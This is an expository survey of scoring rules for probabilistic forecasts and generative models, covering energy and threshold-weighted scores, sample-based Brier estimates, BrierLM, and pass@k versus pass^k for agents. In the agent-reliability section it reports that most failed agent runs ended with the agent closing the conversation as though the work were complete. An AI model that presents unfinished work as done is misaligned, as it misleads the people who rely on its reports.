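An evaluator can score the quantity that matters directly, rather than rely on a general score to detect errors in it. Let T be a summary of an output, such as the total rainfall over a river basin. The evaluator computes T for each sample and for the outcome, then applies a proper score such as the CRPS to the results. If outcomes Y follow the distribution Q, then T(Y) has the distribution that Q implies for it, so no forecast has a better expected score than Q. Pic and colleagues set out this construction in general form, along with the rule that a weighted sum of proper scores is proper if no weight is negative.

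Averaging 50 forecast maps before finding the highest temperature would make a correct forecast look too cool. The hot spots lie in different places on different maps, so the highest temperature on the average map is usually lower than the average of the 50 maps' highest temperatures.

Pic and colleagues tested several such scores on simulated weather maps of 20 by 20 points, with 500 outcomes and 100 samples per forecast. Four false forecasts had the right distribution at every point but the wrong spatial pattern. In two of them, correlations extended too far or not far enough, and the other two were too smooth or too rough. The energy score of the whole map did not significantly separate the too-smooth and too-rough forecasts from the truth. The average energy score of small square patches did, because neighbouring points carry most of the information about the pattern. A score based on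 the differences among four adjacent points separated all four false forecasts from the truth, more clearly than the variogram score did.

Local scores cannot detect errors in how distant regions vary together. Summaries over larger areas can reveal these errors, and they also help with the "double penalty". If a forecast puts a storm 20 kilometres from where it occurs, a point-by-point score penalises it once for missing the storm and again for the false alarm, so a forecast with no storm at all may score better. The shift does not change the total rainfall over a region containing both places.

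### Rare and costly outcomes

Floods and collisions are so rare that they may hardly affect an average score. Scoring forecasts only on the days when a flood occurred is a poor remedy because it rewards overstating the risk. Suppose floods occur on 5% of days and nobody can tell which. An honest forecaster announces a probability of 0.05 every day, and an alarmist announces 1. On flood days alone, the alarmist has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the honest forecaster has 0.90. Over all days, the alarmist's average is 0.95 and the honest forecaster's is 0.05.

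Giving flood days extra weight has the same effect in a milder form. If the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the expected result is

E_Q[w(Y) S(P, Y)] = E_Q[w(Y)] · S(P, Q_w),

where Q_w is the true distribution with each outcome's probability multiplied by its weight and then rescaled to sum to 1. Because S is proper, the best forecast is Q_w instead of Q. Counting flood days ten times as much as other days moves the best announced probability from 5% to 34%.

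Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) quotes a warning from Lerch and colleagues that "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". The problem arises from choosing cases by their outcome, but an evaluator can safely restrict the test to days when the river was already high in the morning, because the forecasters knew that too.

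Threshold-weighted scores emphasize extreme outcomes and remain proper. To focus on rainfall above 30 millimetres, the evaluator replaces every smaller value with 30, in both the samples and the outcome, then computes the CRPS as usual. Suppose four samples are 10, 20, 40 and 60 millimetres, which become 30, 30, 40 and 60. If 12 millimetres fall, the outcome becomes 30 and the fair CRPS is 1.7, while a forecast with every sample below 30 scores 0. If 70 millimetres fall, the first forecast scores 21.7 and the second 40. The score therefore still penalizes false alarms, but is unaffected by differences among amounts below 30 millimetres.

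The same method works for any kernel score, including the energy and variogram scores. In simulations by Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, one forecast was accurate for high values and the other for low values. With 100 outcomes and 100 samples, the unweighted scores did not distinguish between the two. Threshold-weighted scores favoured the forecast that was accurate for high values, and did so more often as the threshold rose.

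When outputs have several components, the choice of replacement matters. When the event was a high total of two components, moving each output whose total fell below the threshold to the nearest point on the boundary barely helped, because differences among the moved points dominated the score. Moving all of these outputs to a single point worked better.

Outcome-weighted scores, an alternative, condition the forecast on the event as well, and compare predicted with actual severity whenever the event occurs. They are proper but ignore the probability the forecast assigned to the event, so the evaluator needs to add a score for that probability. They also fail if none of the samples contains the event, which is common when events are rare. For extreme weather, Allen and colleagues therefore recommend threshold-weighted scores or a related type that weights the distances between outputs. All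 these scores lose some general power, as Allen notes, so they are best used alongside an unweighted score.

### Choosing a set of scores

For the predicted path of a car, the energy score of the whole path is a reasonable main score. Energy scores at separate time steps show when the forecast goes wrong. A variogram score on the distances between the car's positions at different times tests whether the forecast captures how those positions depend on each other. For a planner, the most useful summary may be the smallest gap between the car and another road user. Replacing every gap above 2 metres with 2 metres before computing the CRPS emphasizes near misses.

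A weather field has far more dimensions than the number of samples anyone can draw, so the energy score of the whole map is a poor main score. The CRPS at each place, averaged over the map, evaluates the local forecasts. Energy scores over patches, or a variogram score with weights that fall with distance, evaluate the spatial pattern. Scores for basin totals and for the share of the area above a warning threshold evaluate the quantities forecast users act on, and a threshold-weighted CRPS emphasizes severe weather.

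For a vector of measurements, such as a patient's blood tests, the evaluator first has to put the components on fixed, comparable scales. The CRPS of each component and the energy score of the whole vector are a good start. If the model supplies a density, the logarithmic score is the most sensitive addition. If it supplies only samples, the Dawid-Sebastiani score is useful when there are many more samples than components and the distribution is roughly Gaussian. Otherwise, Ziel and Berk suggest scoring pairs of components, which also shows where the model gets the dependence between components wrong.

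Before relying on any of these sets of scores, an evaluator can check its power as Marcotte and colleagues did with the solar data. The evaluator treats some of the model's own samples as outcomes and deliberately damages the forecast. For example, shuffling each component separately across the samples destroys the correlations but leaves every component's distribution intact. If the scores cannot detect the damage with the planned numbers of samples and outcomes, a tie between two real models on those scores is weak evidence about whether their correlations are right.

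## Scoring text and other discrete outputs from samples alone

The energy score needs a distance between outputs, and text has no natural one. The evaluator doesn't need a distance if the language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The evaluator multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens in a text that a person wrote and takes the logarithmic score of the product. The average score over many texts is the cross-entropy, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text.

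Many systems do not supply the probabilities of their outputs. A company may sell only the outputs. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right, often cannot compute the exact probability of a text. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, notes that many provide a bound instead. The evaluator then has only the model's samples and human-written texts.

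### Why observed frequencies are not enough

An obvious remedy is to draw n samples, treat the share that equals each output as its probability, and compute the squared error. Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner (2022), in *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models*, prove that this is improper for every n. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.1, a model predicts heads with probability p, and p̂ is the share of heads among its n samples. The expected squared error is

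E(p̂ − 0.1)² = (p − 0.1)² + p(1 − p)/n.

The last term is sampling noise, which the model can reduce by becoming more predictable. The best p is 0.056 with ten samples and zero with five or fewer.

Subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) corrects the score, because the subtracted term has expected value p(1 − p)/n for any n ≥ 2. The fair energy score makes the same correction by leaving out pairs of a sample with itself.

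Whether the correction affects a ranking depends on where the noise comes from. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tests methods that predict how often a model will answer a question correctly, and estimates the true success rate from sampled answers. Every method is scored against the same noisy estimate, so the correction lowers all their scores equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. When the samples come from the models being compared, each model has its own noise, and leaving out the correction favours more predictable models.

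### What a fixed number of samples can estimate

Frongillo and colleagues also show that an evaluator can estimate an expected score without bias from a fixed number of samples exactly when that expected score is a polynomial in the model's probabilities. The minimum number of samples needed is the degree of the polynomial.

Nothing else works because the average score is always a polynomial of degree at most n in the output probabilities. A score assigns a number to each possible set of n samples, and the probability of any particular sequence of n samples is a product of n output probabilities. The average score is the sum of these products, weighted by the scores.

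Every polynomial works, because each product of probabilities is the probability of an event that the evaluator can look for in the samples. For example, P(x)³ is the probability that three samples all equal x. If x appears four times among ten samples, then 4 of the 120 groups of three contain only x, which gives an estimate of 0.033. Cubing the observed share of 0.4 would give 0.064, but this method overestimates on average. *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (2026) uses the same group-counting estimator for the probability that k samples coincide.

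The Brier score has degree two, so it needs two samples and one outcome. The sum of the fourth powers of the errors in the probabilities is also lowest only when the probabilities are correct, but it needs four samples and, if the true probabilities are unknown, several independent outcomes for the same input. A score based on one sample has degree one, so it cannot be strictly proper.

Cross-entropy uses −ln P(y), where y is the outcome. This grows without limit as P(y) approaches zero, while a polynomial in probabilities stays bounded, so no fixed number of samples can estimate it without bias. The logarithm does have an infinite series:

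−ln P(y) = (1 − P(y)) + (1 − P(y))²/2 + (1 − P(y))³/3 + …

The kth power is the probability that k samples all miss the outcome, so no fixed number of samples is enough to estimate every term. Frongillo and colleagues therefore draw the number of samples at random from a Poisson distribution, and show that an unbiased estimate of cross-entropy then exists. However, their estimator has infinite variance, because rare draws with very many misses contribute enormous terms.

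Sampling until one sample equals the outcome works better. If the match comes on draw T, the score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1), or zero if the first draw matches. The term 1/k enters only if the first k samples all miss, so the average score equals the series above. The variance never exceeds 1.65. But this method takes 1/P(y) draws on average. With an honest model, that is 1.25 draws for a left turn at the junction, but for a paragraph the number is far too large to be practical.

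### Two samples and one outcome

Written as a reward, so that higher is better, the Brier score is

2P(y) − Σₓ P(x)².

Two samples x₁ and x₂ are enough to estimate it. Each equals the outcome with probability P(y), and they equal each other with probability Σₓ P(x)². An unbiased estimate is therefore

1{x₁ = y} + 1{x₂ = y} − 1{x₁ = x₂}.

The model gets one point for each sample that matches the outcome and loses one point if the samples match each other. Because of this deduction, the average score is highest only when the model's distribution is the true one. Without it, the score would be ordinary accuracy, which rewards always guessing "left".

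| Forecast at the junction | A sample equals the outcome | The two samples agree | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "left" | 80% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Honest, f = 0.8 | 68% | 68% | 0.68 |
| Flattened for k = 6, f = 0.57 | 54% | 51% | 0.57 |

Best-of-six ranks the flattened forecast above the honest one, but the two-sample score puts it last.

Scoring from samples adds noise. With two samples per forecast, the gap between the honest and flattened forecasts reaches twice its standard error after about 390 outcomes. If the evaluator knew the probabilities exactly, about 48 outcomes would be enough. Drawing more samples and averaging over all of them, and over all pairs, reduces the number needed from 390 towards 48.

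This score is another form of the fair energy score, where the distance is 0 between identical outputs and 1 between different ones. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (Gruber and Buettner, 2023) points out that kernel scores such as this one need only one observed outcome per input, so they suit question-answering datasets that give a single answer to each question.

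### BrierLM

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, turned the two-sample estimate into a benchmark for language models. Their model, CALM, predicts a vector that a decoder converts into several tokens, usually four, at once. CALM can produce samples but not probabilities, so the researchers could not compute cross-entropy.

Instead, they give the model a passage of human text, draw two continuations and compare them with what the person wrote next. Brier-1 compares only the next token. Brier-2, Brier-3 and Brier-4 treat the next two, three or four tokens as a single outcome, which must match completely. BrierLM is the geometric mean of the four averages, multiplied by 100. The true distribution maximises all four, so it also maximises their geometric mean if none of the averages is negative.

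Ordinary language models can be scored with both BrierLM and cross-entropy, so the two measures could be compared. Across several such models at different stages of training, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.966 with cross-entropy and a rank correlation of −0.991. The correlations are negative because lower cross-entropy is better. This is good evidence that BrierLM tracks general progress in models of one kind, but weaker evidence about models with unusual faults, since almost any sensible measure improves as a model trains.

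Shao and colleagues used the score to argue that CALM saves computation. The largest CALM model scored 8.53, compared with 8.98 for the largest ordinary model, and needed 37% less computation per token.

BrierLM is well suited to diffusion language models, but researchers studying these models in 2026 proposed other measures. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) combines the variety of tokens in the generated text with generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is under a reference model. Perplexity alone would reward a model for repeating very predictable sentences. Even the combined measure compares the generated text with the reference model's distribution rather than that of human text. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) uses generative perplexity only as an auxiliary diagnostic. Its main measures compare how often one token follows another with the true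 frequencies, so they require a test where the evaluator knows those frequencies.

### When no two samples match

Exact matches quickly become rare as texts get longer. For one small version of CALM, the scores from Brier-1 to Brier-4, multiplied by 100, were 21.81, 6.88, 2.59 and 1.25. If the score halved with each token after that, it would be about two in ten million for a 20-token sentence.

Rare matches also make the estimate noisier relative to its size. For a well-calibrated model with those scores, the standard error over 10,000 test positions would be about 2 to 3% of Brier-1, but 9 to 15% of Brier-4. The same percentage change in either score has the same effect on BrierLM.

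For whole paragraphs, nearly every comparison gives zero, so a model that strings random words together scores the same as a fluent one. A model that writes the same excellent summary twice loses a point, so it scores below both. The score is still strictly proper, but no realistic number of samples would reveal the difference between the random model and the fluent one.

More samples help mainly with the deduction. If two samples have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, about 1,400 samples contain a million pairs, so the evaluator can expect one match. But if the human text also has a probability of one in a million, the same samples have only a 0.14% chance of including it. Even for the deduction, the evaluator cannot choose the right number of samples without knowing how rare matches are. *Instance-optimal estimation of L2-norm* (2026) describes a method that keeps sampling until a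 fixed number of matches have occurred.

BrierLM avoids the problem by scoring short stretches after a human-written beginning. In principle this loses nothing. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that gets every next-token distribution right also gets the distribution of whole texts right. In practice, the model always continues from human text, so the score does not test how it continues from its own mistakes. The evaluator also needs a system that will continue a given text, which a chat service may not do.

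### Grouping answers by meaning

"Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different texts but the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a function that assigns each output to a class by its meaning, which turns the language model into a classifier whose probabilities an evaluator can estimate by sampling. Applying the two-sample score to these classes makes matches far more common. The score is then strictly proper for the distribution of meanings, but proper and not strictly proper for the distribution of texts, because it does not depend on how a model words each answer.

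This holds only if the classes are fixed in advance. Evaluators often ask another language model whether two answers mean the same thing. Its verdicts can be inconsistent, and using them directly as matches can then make the score improper. Suppose the judge accepts two dates as equivalent if they are at most five years apart. It equates 1950 with 1954 and 1954 with 1958, but not 1950 with 1958. If half the reference answers are 1950 and half are 1958, a model that reproduces this distribution scores 0.5 on average, while a model that always answers 1954 scores 1, the maximum, although no reference answer is 1954.

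Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, handle inconsistent verdicts by sorting the answers into classes one at a time. Each answer joins the first class whose first member the judge considers equivalent to it, or starts a new class if there is none. The classes don't overlap, but they depend on the order of the answers. If 1954 comes first, 1950 and 1958 both join its class, while if 1950 comes first, 1958 starts a separate class.

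It is safer to assign each output separately to a class from a list written beforehand. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for checking whether an API provider has changed the model it serves, classifies each response by the tool the model chose. It then compares these choices by exact match, which amounts to measuring the squared distance between the tool frequencies in the two sets of responses.

### Partial credit from kernels and embeddings

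A kernel can give partial credit when two texts are similar but not identical. Exact matching can detect any difference in principle, but a small set of long samples may contain no duplicates. The simplest partial-credit kernel, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used it to test whether companies were serving the language models they advertised. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it detected altered models, such as ones with compressed weights or watermarked outputs, with a median power of 77.4%.

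With this kernel, the average score depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. If the truth is "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" otherwise, a model that writes "New Angeles" and "Los York" equally often gets the same average score as the truth. The score can also miss differences between real models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power to detect compressed versions of smaller models stayed below 20%.

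One way to recover strict propriety is to make similarity fall exponentially with the number of positions that differ. The score then depends on combinations of tokens as well as individual tokens, so the two city forecasts get different scores. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025) uses a length-adjusted kernel of this type. Long texts again look completely different from one another if similarity falls too fast, and the kernel behaves almost like the Hamming kernel if it falls too slowly.

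An evaluator can compare meaning rather than tokens by converting each text into an embedding, a vector that another model computes so that similar texts tend to lie close together. The energy score of these vectors is strictly proper for the distribution of embeddings, but it is strictly proper for the distribution of texts only if different texts always have different vectors. If "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" have nearly the same vector, the score will barely change when a model produces one instead of the other.

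Cosine similarity, a common choice, loses more information. For vectors of length 1, it is equivalent to using squared distance in the energy score, which tests only whether the average vector is right. When Shao and colleagues trained CALM using distances between the model's own vectors rather than text embeddings, its BrierLM was 4.70 with plain distance and 0 with squared distance.

Gruber and Buettner also use embeddings to measure how similar a model's answers are to one another, and from this they predict whether the model will answer correctly. The similarity measure helps identify unreliable answers, but it cannot replace a scoring rule because it ignores the true outcome.

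### Matching people and getting answers right

All these scores reward a model for reproducing the distribution that the outcomes came from, including human mistakes when the outcomes are human texts. Suppose 90% of people write that 17 × 24 is 408 and 10% write 398. A model that imitates them scores 0.82 on the two-sample score, while a model that always writes 408 scores 0.80.

Replacing the human texts with an answer key removes the incentive to copy human mistakes, and a model that is always right then gets the best score. But the score can still rank imperfect models differently from accuracy. A model that is right half the time and almost never repeats a wrong answer scores 0.75, while one that is right 60% of the time but otherwise always gives the same wrong answer scores 0.68, even though a user who asks once would do better with the second model.

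Yu and colleagues found a related problem in training. They rewarded correct answers for agreeing with the model's other answers and wrong answers for disagreeing. They prove that when nearly all answers are wrong, this reward is highest if the wrong answers are all different, so it does not directly encourage the model to find the right one. They therefore added a reward for correctness. For a Llama model, using both rewards instead of correctness alone reduced the average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) on four sets of questions from 0.186 to 0.108. But on the set they had trained on, accuracy was lower with both rewards (27.0%) than with correctness alone (30.8%).

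An evaluator who wants both a correct answer and an honest confidence can have the model state both. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) scores an answer with stated probability q as 2q − q² if it is correct and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a true probability π of being correct, the expected score is 2πq − q², which is highest at q = π, where it equals π². The model therefore maximizes its expected score by giving its most probable answer and an honest probability.

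If only success matters, the evaluator can reduce the classes to "right" and "wrong" and use an answer key. The two-sample score is then 1 if either sample is right and −1 if both are wrong, so its average is 2 × pass@2 − 1. This score measures whether a model succeeds within two attempts, and no longer whether it matches a distribution of texts.

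## At least one success, every success and the average attempt

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A stricter score, pass^k, requires all k to succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the task contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k and p^k to pass^k. Both scores equal the average success rate at k = 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

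### Estimating the scores from n attempts

The evaluator does not know p, only that c of n attempts succeeded. The share c/n estimates p. For the other two scores, the evaluator can count groups of attempts, as with groups of matching texts. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The n attempts contain C(n, k) groups of k. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes, so the estimates for one task are

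pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Both are unbiased for any k up to n, provided that the attempts are independent.

Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts and the evaluator wants to estimate pass^8, the probability that eight attempts all succeed. Each group of eight leaves out two of the ten attempts. There are 45 ways to choose those two, and only one leaves out both failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives a much higher figure, 0.8^8 or 16.8%, because it lets the same successful attempt count several times, as if the evaluator put each attempt back before drawing the next.

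The smaller figure may be too low for this one task. If p is 0.8, the true pass^8 is 16.8%. But the evaluator cannot know that p is 0.8, because the ten attempts could have turned out differently.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Chance if p = 0.8 | Unbiased pass^8 | (c/10)^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
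| Average over all outcomes | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased estimate is usually too low, occasionally far too high, and right on average. Raising the observed rate to the kth power gives an estimate that is 12 points too high on average. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of the noise in the unbiased estimate, but it does not remove the bias in the second estimate. For pass@k, using the observed rate gives an estimate that is too low on average. If p is 0.1, the true pass@10 is 65%, but putting the observed rate from ten attempts into the formula gives 49% on average.

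Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019 to judge programs that a model wrote from pseudocode, and Chen and colleagues added the unbiased estimator in 2021. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) repeat τ-bench's best-known result, that GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on one attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. They label the 25% "pass@8", which is a mistake because pass@8 is never lower than pass@1.

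The formulas also depend on what counts as an attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sets n to the number of unit tests for a single program and c to the number it passes. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although both programs fail. In the paper's simulated benchmark, this mistake raised scores of between 0% and 12.5% to about 96%. A real coding agent, tested on five repository repairs, passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully solved only one task. Jiang and colleagues call their corrected score reliability@k. The name is misleading because the score still uses the pass@k formula, which gives an agent that succeeds in one run out of eight 62.5% at k = 5.

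### Equal averages, different systems

A steady system might solve half the tasks on every attempt and never solve the others, while an erratic system might solve each task on half of its attempts.

| System | Average attempt | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The difference lies in how much the success rate varies from task to task. Let m be the average of p over the tasks and v its variance. The average of p² is then m² + v, so

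pass^2 = m² + v and pass@2 = 2m − m² − v.

Pass@2 and pass^2 add up to 2m, twice the average success rate. If two systems have the same average, the one that scores a point higher on pass@2 therefore scores a point lower on pass^2. For larger k the sum is no longer fixed, but spreading the success rates further apart around the same average still raises pass^k and lowers pass@k.

The average alone is therefore not enough to calculate pass@k or pass^k. If GPT-4o had solved every τ-bench retail task with probability 0.61, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only 1.9% of them. The actual figure was 25%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

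Pass^k, often described as a measure of reliability, measures it only on repeated attempts at the same task. If either imaginary system is given ten different tasks drawn at random from a large pool, its chance of completing all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. A company that gives an agent a stream of unrelated jobs therefore has no reason to prefer the steady system unless it can predict which jobs that system will fail. If the same kinds of job recur, the company can learn which kinds the steady system fails and give those to people. It can't do this with the erratic system, whose failures don't depend on the kind of job.

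### Repeated runs of current systems

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 office tasks in a test environment called Thinkingbox. In each task, the agent handles a request for a fictional retailer, hotel group, insurer, bank or consultancy. It talks to a user simulated by another language model, looks up policies and changes records. A run succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the expected one. In 30 of the tasks, the final reply must also meet certain conditions.

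With n = k = 20, the unbiased estimate of pass@20 is the share of tasks with at least one success, and the estimate of pass^20 is the share with no failures. The table gives both for seven of the models, with pass^20 calculated from the published task counts.

| Model | Average attempt | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
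| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but GPT-6 Astra resembles the steady system and Kimi-K3 resembles the erratic one. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time and gave mixed results on 129. Kimi-K3 passed 68 every time, failed 31 every time and gave mixed results on 408. Among all 18 models, Kimi-K3 ranks first on pass@20 and seventh on pass^20, while GPT-6 Astra ranks eleventh on pass@20 and second on pass^20.

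The paper gives Kimi-K3 a pass^20 of 17.6% because it raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. Li and colleagues chose this biased estimate because the unbiased one gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. But the published figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly its share of tasks without a failure, as the unbiased estimate would give, so the column probably mixes the two. The choice of estimate changes one place in the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeds on 32% of attempts, is behind Kimi-K3 on the published score but passed 70 tasks every time, two more than Kimi-K3. Using a smaller k would be a better way to reduce the number of zeros. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs scores zero on the unbiased pass^20 but 75% on pass^5.

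Pass^20 is also very sensitive to faults that have little to do with the model. Li and colleagues count technical errors as failures, so if these errors end 1% of runs, a model that never makes a mistake gets a pass^20 of only 82%. The simulated user also words its replies differently from run to run and sometimes makes things up. An automatic audit flagged 6.3% of its follow-up messages for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they checked. Some of the inconsistency in results therefore comes from the simulated user rather than the agent. Including it in the score is arguably fair for a deployed assistant, since real customers vary too.

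On tasks like these, a business can rarely make use of a high pass@20, because an agent cannot send a refund twenty times and keep the best one. In an analysis of failed runs from 12 of the models, 85% ended with the agent closing the conversation as though the work were complete, so without an outside check nobody would know to retry.

Agents that operate a desktop computer show a similar gap. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in the OSWorld benchmark. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) and about 36% all ten times (pass^10). They then used three runs per task to look for the causes of the gap.

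Randomness in the model's choice of words was only part of the explanation. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for an open model called OpenCUA but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the grading script would accept, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude. In some of the original failures, the agent had probably made a reasonable choice that the script did not accept, so a low pass^k can result from the task as well as the agent.

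Longer tasks leave more room for error, but how much performance drops depends on the type of work. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. In software engineering, average credit fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The ranking of the models also changed by several places between medium and very long tasks, so a consistency score from short tasks is a poor predictor of consistency on long ones.

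Models are inconsistent even on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts in families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and with four tries they all reached 100% on the family version of pass@k. They averaged 85.8% on the family version of pass^k, which requires success across repeated runs and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

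A small error rate is enough to produce a drop from 97% to 86%. If each attempt independently succeeds 97% of the time, four attempts all succeed 89% of the time, and sixteen all succeed 61% of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five test models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the prompts were not typical easy questions. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. The results show that strong models still have such weak spots, but do not give the error rate on everyday requests.

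### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

Researchers also disagree about what training does, and the evidence depends on the choice of k. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers have a model attempt problems with checkable answers, then adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained this way beat their base models, the versions before this training, when each had one or a few attempts per problem, but that the base models often solved more problems with hundreds of attempts. Many took this as evidence that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but causes it to lose the ability to find others.

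In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object that a large k rewards lucky guesses. If a question has 30 plausible numeric answers, someone who picks one at random has a pass@16 of 42% and a pass@100 of 97%. In one set of probability problems, the correct answers took only 30 different values, and a Qwen model tuned to follow instructions but not trained on these problems solved every one at least once in 8,192 attempts. With so few possible answers, that result is weak evidence that the model understood all the problems.

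Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of tasks that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. On this measure the steady system stays at 50% for every threshold above zero, while the erratic one scores 100% up to τ = 0.5 and zero beyond it. The curve contains the other scores. If G(τ) is the value at threshold τ, then

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) G(τ) dτ,

with τ running from 0 to 1. To see why, take a task with success rate p. It counts towards G(τ) for every τ up to p, and the weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) adds up to 1 − (1 − p)^k over that range. At k = 1 the weight is constant, so the area under the curve is the average success rate. At k = 256, more than 92% of the weight lies on thresholds below 1%, which is where lucky guesses matter. The same argument gives pass^k with the weight kτ^(k − 1). At k = 20, almost 99% of that weight lies above τ = 0.8.

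Dragoi and colleagues tested the Qwen model and versions of it they had trained with five reinforcement learning methods. On probability problems that differed from the training problems, the original model did best with a very large number of attempts, but its lead disappeared once they required a success rate of 2.5%. Changing the required success rate, τ, also changed the order of the trained models. On a set of integration problems, the common method GRPO had the highest average success rate, 59.7%, and also came first at τ = 0.2. At τ = 0.8, it covered 48.7% of the problems, while KL-Cov, a method meant to keep a model's outputs varied, covered 56.3%.

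Cover@τ screens out guessing only if its threshold is above the guessing rate for that kind of question, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions. Estimates are also unstable for tasks with success rates near the threshold. A task with a true success rate of exactly 0.8 should count toward Cover@0.8, but ten attempts would leave it out 32% of the time. And if a system has a reliable checker, as with formal proofs, a solution that turns up once in 200 attempts is useful, but a high threshold excludes it.

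*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, published in July 2026, examines which problems a model can no longer solve after RLVR. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on olympiad-level mathematics three times, using different random seeds, and sampled 256 attempts per test problem. The last column of the table shows a modified method, explained below.

| k | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with anchoring |
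|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

The base model overtakes the GRPO model only at the largest numbers of samples, and by less than a point, which is about the variation between seeds. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, it never does. The change is much larger on problems that the base model rarely solves. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points on those that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. On average, the trained model never solved 654 problems that the base model had solved at least once.

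The proposed explanation is that training produces too few correct attempts at hard problems. GRPO compares eight attempts at a problem and learns from the differences in their rewards. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of cases, and GRPO then learns almost nothing from the problem. Training on easier problems also makes the model more likely to use its usual approaches in general, so it can stop producing the rare correct approach before training has reinforced it.

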